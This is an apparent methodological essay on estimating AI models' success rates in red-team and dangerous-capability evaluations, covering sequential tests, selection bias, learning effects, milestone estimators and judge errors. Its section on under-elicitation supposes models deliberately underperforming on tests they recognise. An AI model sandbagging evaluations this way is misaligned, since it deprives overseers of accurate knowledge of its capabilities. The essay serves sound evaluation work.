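3. Keep p in the interval if the average is less than 20 times the probability at p.

If p is the true rate, the ratio of these two probabilities starts at 1 and on average neither rises nor falls. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason.

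For 3 successes in 10 trials, this method gives an interval of 3.7% to 73.3%, compared with 6.7% to 65.2% for the Clopper-Pearson method. The interval is 11 percentage points wider because it allows the tester to choose when to stop.

An evaluator who only needs to know whether the rate is below a limit can use a more efficient version, Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, which compares the limit with a single lower rate. If the limit is 5% and the lower rate is 1%, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.95 and each success divides it by 5. The evaluator can declare the rate below 5% once the ratio reaches 20, which takes 73 straight failures. Each success adds about 39 to the number of failures required.

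The fixed test needs only 59 failures in a row, but a model with a true success rate of 1% passes it 55% of the time. With Wald's test, the evaluator can continue after a success, and the same model eventually passes after about 120 trials on average, which is still far more than most red-team studies can run.

### Picking the best approach

Testers usually try several approaches and report the one that worked best. Suppose they try five approaches ten times each, and all five have a true success rate of 20%. The best approach then has an average observed rate of 35%. With twenty equally good approaches, the average for the best is 45%. Each approach's count is accurate, but the reported rate overestimates the true rate on average because the tester selected the highest count.

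The remedy is to retest the chosen approach on fresh trials and leave the original ten out of the estimate. In this example, ten fresh trials give an average estimate of 20%. Pooling them with the original ten gives 28%, which removes only half of the bias.

The bias is smaller when one approach really is better. If one has a true rate of 40% and the other four have 10%, the observed rate of the chosen approach averages 41%. The testers choose the better approach 86% of the time, so the true rate of the chosen approach averages 36%, and so does the retest. An attacker who found the best approach would reach 40%. The retest measures only the approach the testers found, and an attacker with more resources may find a better one. An evaluator who cares about such an attacker may want to use more trials for the search, as long as some remain for the retest.

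Testers can introduce the opposite bias by dropping approaches that start badly. Suppose an approach has a true success rate of 20%. A tester runs five trials, then runs five more if at least one succeeded and otherwise stops. The observed success rate averages 16.7%, because an unlucky start with no successes is recorded as 0%, while a lucky start is diluted by further trials.

Xinkun Nie and colleagues proved in 2018 that the average result for each option is biased downward, or at best unbiased, under a broad class of rules that give more trials to whichever option looks best. They also proposed a correction that accounts for how the results determined the sampling. A single red-team study can produce rates that are too low on average for the individual approaches and too high for the one the testers select as the best.

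### When the sampling rule drops out of the likelihood

Adaptive sampling has advantages too. Kazdan and colleagues always choose the task with the fewest successes so far, because hard tasks matter most when predicting success over many attempts. They break ties by choosing the task with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they calculate that the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2N − 1)), where p is the task's success rate and N is the number of attempts the prediction covers. For N = 100, this is highest at p = 0.5%.

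When the tester uses earlier results to choose the next task, the evaluator can still use the ordinary beta-binomial likelihood. The probability of the whole log is a product with two factors for each trial: the probability that the tester chose the task, given the earlier results, and the probability of the outcome on that task. The first factor doesn't depend on the success rates or the parameters α and β, so it multiplies the likelihood by the same amount for all parameter values and doesn't move the maximum. The same argument covers stopping, since the decision to stop also depends on earlier results.

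The argument has two conditions. First, the choice must depend only on results in the log, or on something unrelated to the success rates, such as a coin toss. If a tester continues with a task because a failed attempt came close, but the log contains only "failure", the decision carries information about the success rate that the likelihood leaves out. Second, each attempt at a task must have the same chance of success, whatever happened before.

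Moment estimators lack this protection. They set a sample average equal to the value the model predicts for it, and that prediction depends on how the tester chose the trials. Take the earlier example in which half the tasks have a success rate of 2% and half have 50%, so the average is 26%. Suppose the tester moves on from each task after the first success or after five failures. With a very large number of tasks, four estimators of the average would give:

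| Estimator | Estimate of the 26% average |
|---|---|
| Average of the tasks' success shares | 37% |
| Total successes divided by total trials | 16% |
| Beta-binomial maximum likelihood | 27% |
| Share of first attempts that succeed | 26% |

The first estimator is too high because stopping at a success inflates the share of each task's trials that succeed. The second is too low because the hard tasks receive most of the trials. Maximum likelihood comes close to the true value even though a beta distribution is the wrong shape for tasks with only two success rates. An evaluator could repair the moment equations by recalculating the expected averages under the tester's rule, but would need to know that rule exactly. To use maximum likelihood, the evaluator needs to know only that the rule depended on nothing outside the log.

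Kazdan and colleagues mention a related problem with two rival methods for predicting success over many attempts. One is a regression that needs the same number of attempts at every task, and the other is a binned fit that does not suit observed success rates that differ in precision.

The share of first attempts that succeed is a useful check in any such study. The tester makes the first attempt at each task before any result on that task can affect the sampling, so this share is unbiased if the tester didn't choose tasks based on earlier results and learned nothing from one task that helps with the next. However, it is imprecise because it uses only one trial per task.

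### Why the estimate can still be biased

If a participant's behaviour is stable, the order of data collection cannot bias inference that uses only the likelihood, including Bayesian inference. It can still make the estimate too high or too low on average over repeated studies. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, a paper on choosing trials in perception experiments, repeats the common claim that order cannot bias inference when behaviour is stable. This claim is wrong if "bias" means that average error.

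If a tester stops at the first success and it comes on trial ten, the likelihood is p(1 − p)^9, just as it would be for one success in ten planned trials. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore 10% in both cases. But the planned study always has ten trials, while the other could have ended after one. Averaged over repeated studies, the estimate equals the true rate when ten trials are planned and is far above it when the tester stops at the first success.

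An interval with guaranteed coverage seems safer than a Bayesian estimate when a developer has an interest in the result and the data are too few to outweigh a disputed prior. A Bayesian evaluator would say that only the observed results matter, and that a sensible prior already prevents an early success from implying a rate of 100%. This is reasonable if people agree on the prior. The bias shrinks as data accumulate, as the table for 1 to 10 successes shows, but few red-team studies collect enough data to make it small.

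### When attempts build on earlier attempts

Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts at a task are independent and have a fixed success rate. They exclude methods in which a model reflects on its failures, repairs code after seeing it run, or adapts an attack to the target's earlier answers. With these methods, the chance of success depends on earlier attempts, so the ordinary likelihood is wrong even if every attempt is logged.

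The effect on predictions can be large. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success on the first attempt and learns enough from each failure to raise the chance on the next attempt by one percentage point. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 92%. An evaluator who measured the 2% rate on first attempts and applied the formula for independent attempts would predict 33%.

Learning from success causes the opposite error. Suppose a tester succeeds 5% of the time until the first success, which reveals something that raises the rate to 50%. Over 20 attempts, the average success rate is 21%. Applying the formula to this average gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but the true chance is only 64%, because the rate stays at 5% until the first success.

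In the second example, the variance of a tester's success count is five times what it would be for independent trials with the same average, so 20 attempts give about as much information as four independent ones. More attempts by the same tester would not give a better estimate of the 21%, because the average share rises towards 50% as the session gets longer. The evaluator can avoid the problem by treating the whole session as one trial, whose outcome is whether the tester succeeded within 20 attempts. Results from different testers are independent if the testers don't share what they learn. This leaves far fewer trials, but the usual methods for a single success rate apply to them.

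If a tester improves steadily with practice, the main problem with the overall success share is how to interpret it. When the tester's success rate rises evenly from 5% to 35% over 20 trials, the share estimates the average rate of 20% reasonably well. But 20% describes neither a beginner nor someone who has finished learning, so the evaluator needs to decide which of them represents the threat.

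Twenty trials are too few to detect most learning. *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, another perception paper, checks for learning by comparing the first and second halves of the trials. Even an improvement from 1 success in the first ten trials to 5 in the second ten would give p = 0.14 on Fisher's exact test. An evaluator can combine this comparison across several testers. A moving average of recent trials is less useful because it assumes a constant success rate within each window. Deliano, Tabelow and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, showed that this assumption causes systematic errors when performance changes quickly.

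### Drift in perception experiments

The closest experimental evidence on fitted half-success points comes from perception research, where participants learn, tire and lose concentration over hundreds of trials. Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, simulated participants whose behaviour changed during the experiment, then fitted the usual curves, which assume constant behaviour. The confidence intervals were too narrow, and collecting more trials did not correct this.

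The beta-binomial model shows how this can happen. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) applies it to blocks of trials at the same difficulty instead of tasks, and writes the intraclass correlation ρ as η². If η is 0.2, the variance of a block's share of successes is about twice that of independent trials for blocks of 25 and about five times for blocks of 100. An analysis that assumes independence therefore gives intervals that are too narrow by a factor of 1.4 for blocks of 25 and 2.2 for blocks of 100. Longer blocks narrow these intervals without reducing the variation between blocks.

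Fründ and colleagues proposed widening the intervals after the fit. According to Schütt and colleagues, the correction factor depends on how widely the results scatter around the fitted curve. In general, if the scatter has four times the variance that independent trials would produce, the intervals should be about twice as wide. In Fründ and colleagues' simulations, the adjustment worked almost regardless of the number of trials and the kind of change in behaviour. It would be harder to apply to a small red-team study. Schütt and colleagues warn that simple variance-based measures of scatter are biased in small samples and unsuitable when expected success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

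Schütt and colleagues instead estimate η together with the curve. Their Bayesian method averages over the plausible values of all five parameters: the half-success point, the curve's width, the lapse rate, the guessing rate and η. They tested it on 180,000 simulated data sets with 50 to 800 trials each:

| Variation between blocks | Intraclass correlation ρ | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
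| Moderate (η = 0.2) | 0.04 | 92% to 97% |
| Strong (η = 0.5) | 0.25 | About 80% for the half-success point and 85% for the width, with trials in blocks |

Coverage fell in the second case because the default prior favours small values of η. A uniform prior made the intervals slightly too wide when variation was strong and much too wide when trials were independent.

They also simulated participants whose trials depended on one another in other ways. One participant's half-success point drifted slowly up and down, and another's depended on whether the previous answer was correct. The intervals for the half-success point contained the true value between 75% and 98% of the time, and did worst for the drifting participant. Intervals that assumed independence did worse whenever the dependence added variance, and the shortfall grew with the number of trials.

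The default prior seems unsuitable for AI tasks. In 489 real data sets from perception experiments, Schütt and colleagues never found an η above 0.35, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.12. The agent evaluations in the previous section had a ρ of roughly 0.35 to 0.7, well beyond even the strong variation in the simulations. An evaluator who treats each task as a block therefore needs a prior that allows much larger values of η. Estimating η also takes about ten or more blocks, and it is impossible if every block is a single trial, as often happens when the tester changes the difficulty after each result.

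Random variation and learning require different groupings of trials. Schütt and colleagues found that combining blocks did little harm when success rates varied at random. But if a participant improves steadily, combining early and late trials can hide the change because the low and high success rates average out. The estimate of η may then be close to zero even though the success rate changed substantially.

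### Flatter curves

Pooling sessions with different half-success points also makes the fitted curve too shallow. Suppose a tester working with a model has a half-success point of 2 hours in the first session and 8 hours in the second, with a logistic slope of 2 per doubling of task length in both. For 2-hour tasks, the success rate is 50% in the first session and 98% in the second, or 74% on average. For 8-hour tasks, the average is 26%. A logistic curve through these two averages has a half-success point of 4 hours and a slope of only about 1. An evaluator who overlooked the tester's improvement might conclude that success depends only weakly on task length.

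Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg measured this effect in simulated detection experiments with about 240 responses each (*Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, 2015). When the half-success point drifted, a fit that ignored time estimated the point's average well but underestimated the slope. Adding time to the regression corrected the slope if the drift was linear, but not if it levelled off. A moving window of 25 responses worked for every kind of drift they tried. For one of their two human participants, the moving window gave a slope nearly ten times as steep as the fit that ignored time.

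The problem is not always serious. In *The slope of the psychometric function and non-stationarity of thresholds*, Wallis, Baker and colleagues (2013) collected over 25,000 trials from each of two practised observers. The average slope was 2.78 when they pooled the sessions and 3.16 when they fitted each session separately. They concluded that pooling was slightly more accurate, because the separate fits had too few trials and overestimated the slope. Drift was small in these observers, who were two of the paper's authors. Red-team testers who are new to a model probably change much more, but they also complete far fewer trials, so fitting each session separately is seldom realistic. When several testers change in similar ways over time, adding one parameter for session or time is a reasonable compromise.

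Before starting, an evaluator can simulate learning to see how it would affect the planned analysis. The software package psignifit includes one simulated participant whose parameters move closer to a final value after each trial, and another with random variation between blocks.

### What to log

Each of these corrections depends on information that a final count of successes and failures leaves out. Testers can record most of it with little effort while they work:

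| Entry in the log | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every attempt in order, including failed and abandoned ones | Look for learning, analyse first attempts and rebuild the likelihood |
| The planned stopping rule and any departure from it | Choose a valid estimator and interval |
| The reason for each choice of task or approach, including near misses | Check whether the choices depended only on recorded results |
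| Labels for the task, approach, tester and session | Count the approaches tried, group the trials and estimate drift |
| Whether the attempt started fresh or used earlier ones, and which | Separate independent attempts from a continued search |
| Whether the trial was part of the search or a planned retest | Estimate the chosen approach's success rate without selection bias |
| The versions of the model, tools and scoring method | Avoid mistaking a change in the test for learning |

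The log can omit the details of an attack, since these calculations need only a neutral label such as "approach 3". When an AI agent makes the attempts, testers should also record what it keeps from one attempt to the next, such as notes, files or conversation history. Two runs from the same starting state can be independent draws, but if the agent can read notes from the first run during the second, the evaluator should treat both runs as parts of one longer attempt.

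## Testing whether a published comparison of estimators applies

Finite-sample rankings of estimators from other fields generally don't carry over to dangerous-capability trials. A study of floods or factory defects may show convincingly that one estimator is more accurate than another in samples of ten, but the result depends on what the study estimated and how its data arose. An evaluator can rely on a published ranking only if the study resembles the red-team trials in six respects:

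- The target quantity. In the six-task example, maximum likelihood and the method of moments almost agree on the average success rate, but they predict 84% and 66% for success within 100 attempts.
- The model family. Maximum likelihood did badly on floods partly because of absurd shape parameters, and the beta-binomial model has no such parameter.
- The region of parameters. Adding one success and one failure to ten trials reduces the error when the true rate is 20% and nearly doubles it when the true rate is 5%. Dangerous-capability trials often have low rates and many tasks without a success.
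- The numbers of groups and trials. Thirty attempts at six tasks provide only six observations of how tasks differ.
- The dependence between trials. If testers choose tasks in the light of earlier results, the usual moment equations are wrong, while the likelihood may still be right.
- The cost of errors. Most studies treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but wrongly clearing a dangerous model may be far worse than wrongly restricting a safe one.

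Suppose an evaluator has six tasks with five attempts each, wants to predict success within 100 attempts, and hopes to choose an estimator from one of three published rankings:

| Does it match? | Extreme floods: probability-weighted moments over plain maximum likelihood | Chen and Xiao: maximum likelihood over moments | Gadrich and Katriel: maximum likelihood over moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | No: the size of rare floods | Partly: the parameter α, which drives predictions over many attempts | No: the average number of defects per item |
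| Model family | No: generalized extreme-value distribution | Partly: beta distribution, but with directly observed proportions | No: defect counts from two inspectors |
| Low rates and many zeros | No | No: a proportion of exactly zero cannot occur | No: ten defects per item |
| Groups and trials | Partly: small and moderate samples | Partly: 5 to 20 proportions | No: at least 100 items |

All three studies also assume independent observations, and none gives extra weight to the more dangerous kind of error. The beta-distribution study comes closest to the evaluator's situation, but an evaluator sees only five attempts per task, and zero successes in five could result from a success rate of 0.1% or 20%. That study justifies trying maximum likelihood, but not assuming it will be more accurate.

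### No direct test on red-team counts

No published study seems to have compared maximum likelihood with a moment fit of the beta-binomial model on red-team data. The closest comparisons, by Feng and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues, looked at success over many attempts and did not include a proper moment fit.

Feng and colleagues simulated the maximum likelihood fit with 159 tasks. The estimates of α and β improved substantially between 5 and 10 attempts per task, and with 50 attempts they were almost as precise as with 1,000. This is encouraging for large automated tests, but an evaluator with six tasks can't learn much from it.

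Elsewhere in language-model research, the choice between the two methods seems to rest on convenience. *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation* (2025) describes both methods for fitting a beta distribution and uses the method of moments because it is quicker to compute. Speed hardly matters for a red-team study that needs only one fit. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) mentions informal experiments in which fitting a beta-binomial model by moments generally gave negative values of α and β, which are impossible. This finding is more relevant, because an estimator that often gives no usable answer can look accurate in a comparison that leaves out its failures.

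### An audit of two capability estimators

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating how often a model succeeds at tasks it almost never completes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined both as statistical estimators. It appears to be the only such study of methods designed for dangerous-capability evaluations.

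The milestone method divides a task into steps that the model must complete in a fixed order. For each step, the evaluator starts the model as if it had completed the earlier ones and measures how often it succeeds. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

(Phuong and colleagues use a Bayesian version of this formula.)

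If a task has two steps, each with a success rate of 5%, the model completes the whole task once in 400 runs on average. With 100 full runs, the standard error is 0.50 percentage points, and the estimate is zero in 78% of studies. With 100 attempts at each step, the standard error is 0.16 points, and the estimate is zero in only about 1% of studies. Testing the steps separately helps less when there are few trials. With ten attempts at each step, the estimate is still zero in 84% of studies, compared with 98% for ten full runs.

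Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate never has the larger variance. Their proof uses an approximation for the variance of a product, but the result also holds exactly. Let p be the success rate for the whole task, pᵢ the rate for step i, and aᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1. With N attempts at each step, the two variances are

- milestone method: p² × [(1 + a₁/N)(1 + a₂/N)… − 1]
- full runs: p² × [(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)… − 1]/N.

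When the brackets are multiplied out, each term in the first line is divided by N at least once and each term in the second exactly once, so the first variance can't be larger than the second.

The method is biased because it assumes a fixed route. If the model can skip a step, change the order or find another solution, the product leaves out those successes.

Expert best-of-N is for tasks on which the model gets stuck even with milestones. Each time the model has to act, it generates N continuations. The evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigns them, and an expert picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i, the estimate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

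This method resembles importance sampling, which makes rare events common and then reweights the results to correct for it. The correct weight is the probability of a path under the model alone, divided by its probability with the expert's help. If nearly every continuation makes progress, the expert hardly changes anything and the weight should be close to 1. The method never gives a weight above 1/2, so each trivial extra step at least halves the estimate.

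Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten harmless tasks with two to eight milestones, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. For the expert method, they made three runs per task with 16 continuations at each step. They scored the full runs in two ways, first by the final answer alone and then by whether the model also submitted every milestone correctly and in order:

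| Task | Correct final answer | Every milestone also correct | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following puzzles through folders | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Changing and running a program twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 46% | 44% | 3% |

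The milestone method worked well when success required every milestone. When only the final answer counted, which is closer to what matters in a real attack, its estimates were 14 percentage points too low on average, and the true rate lay outside its 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks. Two of those seven were misses of less than two points, and the "true" rates are themselves estimates from 100 runs each, so the evidence for the other five misses is much stronger. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, so I expect larger underestimates on open-ended ones.

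The expert method's estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the actual success rates. On the doubling task, an expert who accepts the first continuation at each of eight steps always gets 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, so the estimate has no variance but is 96 points too low.

### What followed the audit

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the literature on rare events, and later work has done so. They noted that the milestone method is related to subset simulation, an engineering technique that reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts subset simulation to language models and uses the data to choose the intermediate events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, developed a form of importance sampling and checked it against known probabilities as low as one in a billion,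 though only on small models.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what an evaluator can conclude when every milestone attempt fails. Suppose a task has four milestones and the model fails all ten attempts at each. If the four success rates are equal, the 97.5% upper confidence bound on that rate is 8.8%, because 0.912^40 is 2.5%. The chance of four successes in a row is then at most 0.006%.

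How many attempts can be considered safe given this record depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. An evaluator who reports "no successes at any milestone" therefore also needs to state how the agent could recover from failure.

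These guarantees still assume that the agent has no alternative route, which caused trouble in the audit. They also assume that success rates in deployment don't exceed those measured from prepared starting points, whatever has happened before. A limit on the average rate is not enough. Suppose 5% of campaigns have favourable conditions, in which every attempt succeeds, and every attempt fails in the rest. An agent that keeps its progress would then complete two milestones in two attempts in 5% of campaigns, compared with 0.25% if attempts were independent.

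### Rates that measure different things

A comparison can also fail before anyone chooses an estimator. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. In one of their examples, a published comparison of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat gave success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt and scored the most promising one. For the second, they scored a single response.

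If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come largely from the number of attempts, so it doesn't show that the first method is better. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts.

No estimator can fix this, because each figure may accurately estimate a different quantity. In the six-task example, likewise, 20% of the thirty attempts succeeded, but 50% of the tasks were solved within five attempts.

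Errors by the judge are different, since an evaluator can correct for them if their rates are known. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates average 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. To recover the true rate for each system, the evaluator subtracts the false acceptance rate from the measured rate and divides by the difference between the judge's two rates. For the first system, this gives (46 − 16)/(76 − 16) = 50%.

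This correction is a moment estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood for the same kind of problem and compares it with several alternatives, including one that relies only on human labels. With either the moment estimator or constrained maximum likelihood, the evaluator has to learn the judge's error rates separately for each system.

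### When the model does not show its best

Under-elicitation means that a test doesn't bring out what the model can do, perhaps because the prompts or tools are poor or because the model holds back. Kaur (2026) emphasises in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed rate is a property of the whole procedure, including the elicitation, the scoring rule and the sampling. Changing any of these changes the rate even though the model is the same.

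Suppose a model would succeed 30% of the time with good tools but succeeds 2% of the time with the evaluator's tools. After 6 successes in 300 trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.7% to 4.3%. The whole interval is below a limit of 5%, even though the rate that matters is 30%. More trials would not correct this error, because they would only narrow the interval around 2%.

Weak elicitation also makes failures less informative. Kaur measures how informative a failure is by how many times as often a safe model fails as a dangerous one. If a procedure succeeds on 90% of attempts with a dangerous model and 10% with a safe one, a single failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 9. If poor tools reduce the 90% to 15%, the evaluator needs about 38 failures in a row for the same evidence.

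Models can strategically underperform on tests they recognise, so repeated trials can all fail for the same hidden reason. An evaluator might start with an 80% belief that a model lacks a capability, a 10% belief that it has the capability and would show it, and a 10% belief that it has the capability and would hide it on every trial. However many trials fail, the failures can rule out only the second possibility, so they can lower the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to about 11%, but no further.

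One response is to act before the measured capability reaches the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes safety buffers measured in months or in effective compute, which combines training compute and efficiency. A buffer gives some protection against under-elicitation, but evaluators can't determine from the red-team counts how large it needs to be.

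### A simulation check

When no published ranking fits, an evaluator can simulate the planned study and compare the estimators directly:

1. State the quantity to recover, its true value in the simulation and the limit for the decision.
2. Generate trials with the numbers of tasks and attempts in the real study and with the dependence that the evaluator suspects.
3. Apply every candidate estimator to the same simulated data. Decide beforehand what to report when a fit fails.
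4. Record the bias, the root mean squared error, the coverage of the intervals and the share of failed fits. Also record how often the verdict falls on the wrong side of the limit, separately for each direction.
5. Repeat the exercise for other plausible true values and kinds of dependence.

Moschen and Carvalho used a similar procedure to compare six estimation strategies for their four-parameter model, with 1,000 simulated data sets at each sample size. An estimate of 95% coverage has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 data sets and 0.4 points with 10,000. Yang and colleagues add that a simulation can miss the rare, very large errors that dominate the mean squared error, so the error that 95% of the estimates stay within is also worth recording.

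A design could use six tasks with five attempts each to judge whether the chance of success within 100 attempts exceeds a limit of 50%. It could be tested in two settings, both with an average success rate of 10%. In the first, ρ is 1/3 (α = 0.2, β = 1.8) and the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 57%. In the second, ρ is 1/2 (α = 0.1, β = 0.9) and the true chance is 41%. The correct verdicts are therefore opposite even though the average success rate is the same.

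For each setting, the evaluator generates 10,000 studies in which the six tasks have independent success rates, and another 10,000 in which the tasks come from three templates, two per template, and tasks from the same template share a success rate. Neither estimator uses information about the templates. The evaluator fits each study by maximum likelihood and by the method of moments, and resamples the tasks to get a 95% interval for each fit.

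Some of the outcomes are simple enough to calculate without simulation:

| True success within 100 attempts | Tasks | Studies with no successes | Studies with exactly one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | Independent | 16% | 17% |
| 57% | Two per template | 29% | 16% |
| 41% | Independent | 24% | 15% |
| 41% | Two per template | 41% | 12% |

If all thirty attempts fail, the natural estimate of success within 100 attempts is 0%. If exactly one succeeds, maximum likelihood gives 97% and the moment fit gives 91%, because a single success is almost no evidence that the tasks differ. In a third to a half of these studies, a single attempt can therefore move the estimate from one extreme to the other, and both methods give the same verdict. When the true value is 57% and tasks share templates, 29% of studies reach a wrong "below the limit" verdict through having no successes alone.

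Changing the estimator can't help in those studies, but adding tasks makes them rarer. With twelve independent tasks instead of six, the share of studies with no successes falls from 16% to 3% in the first setting and from 24% to 6% in the second. The full simulation would show how the two methods compare in the remaining studies, where they can disagree.

At least one further setting should violate the beta-binomial model's assumptions, because simulating data from an estimator's own model tends to favour that estimator. For example, 60% of the tasks could be impossible, with a success rate of 25% on the rest. The average success rate is again 10%, and the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 40%.

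If one estimator makes fewer of the serious errors in every plausible setting, the evaluator has a good reason to use it. If the ranking changes between settings, the evaluator should report both estimates and the assumptions under which each estimator performs better.
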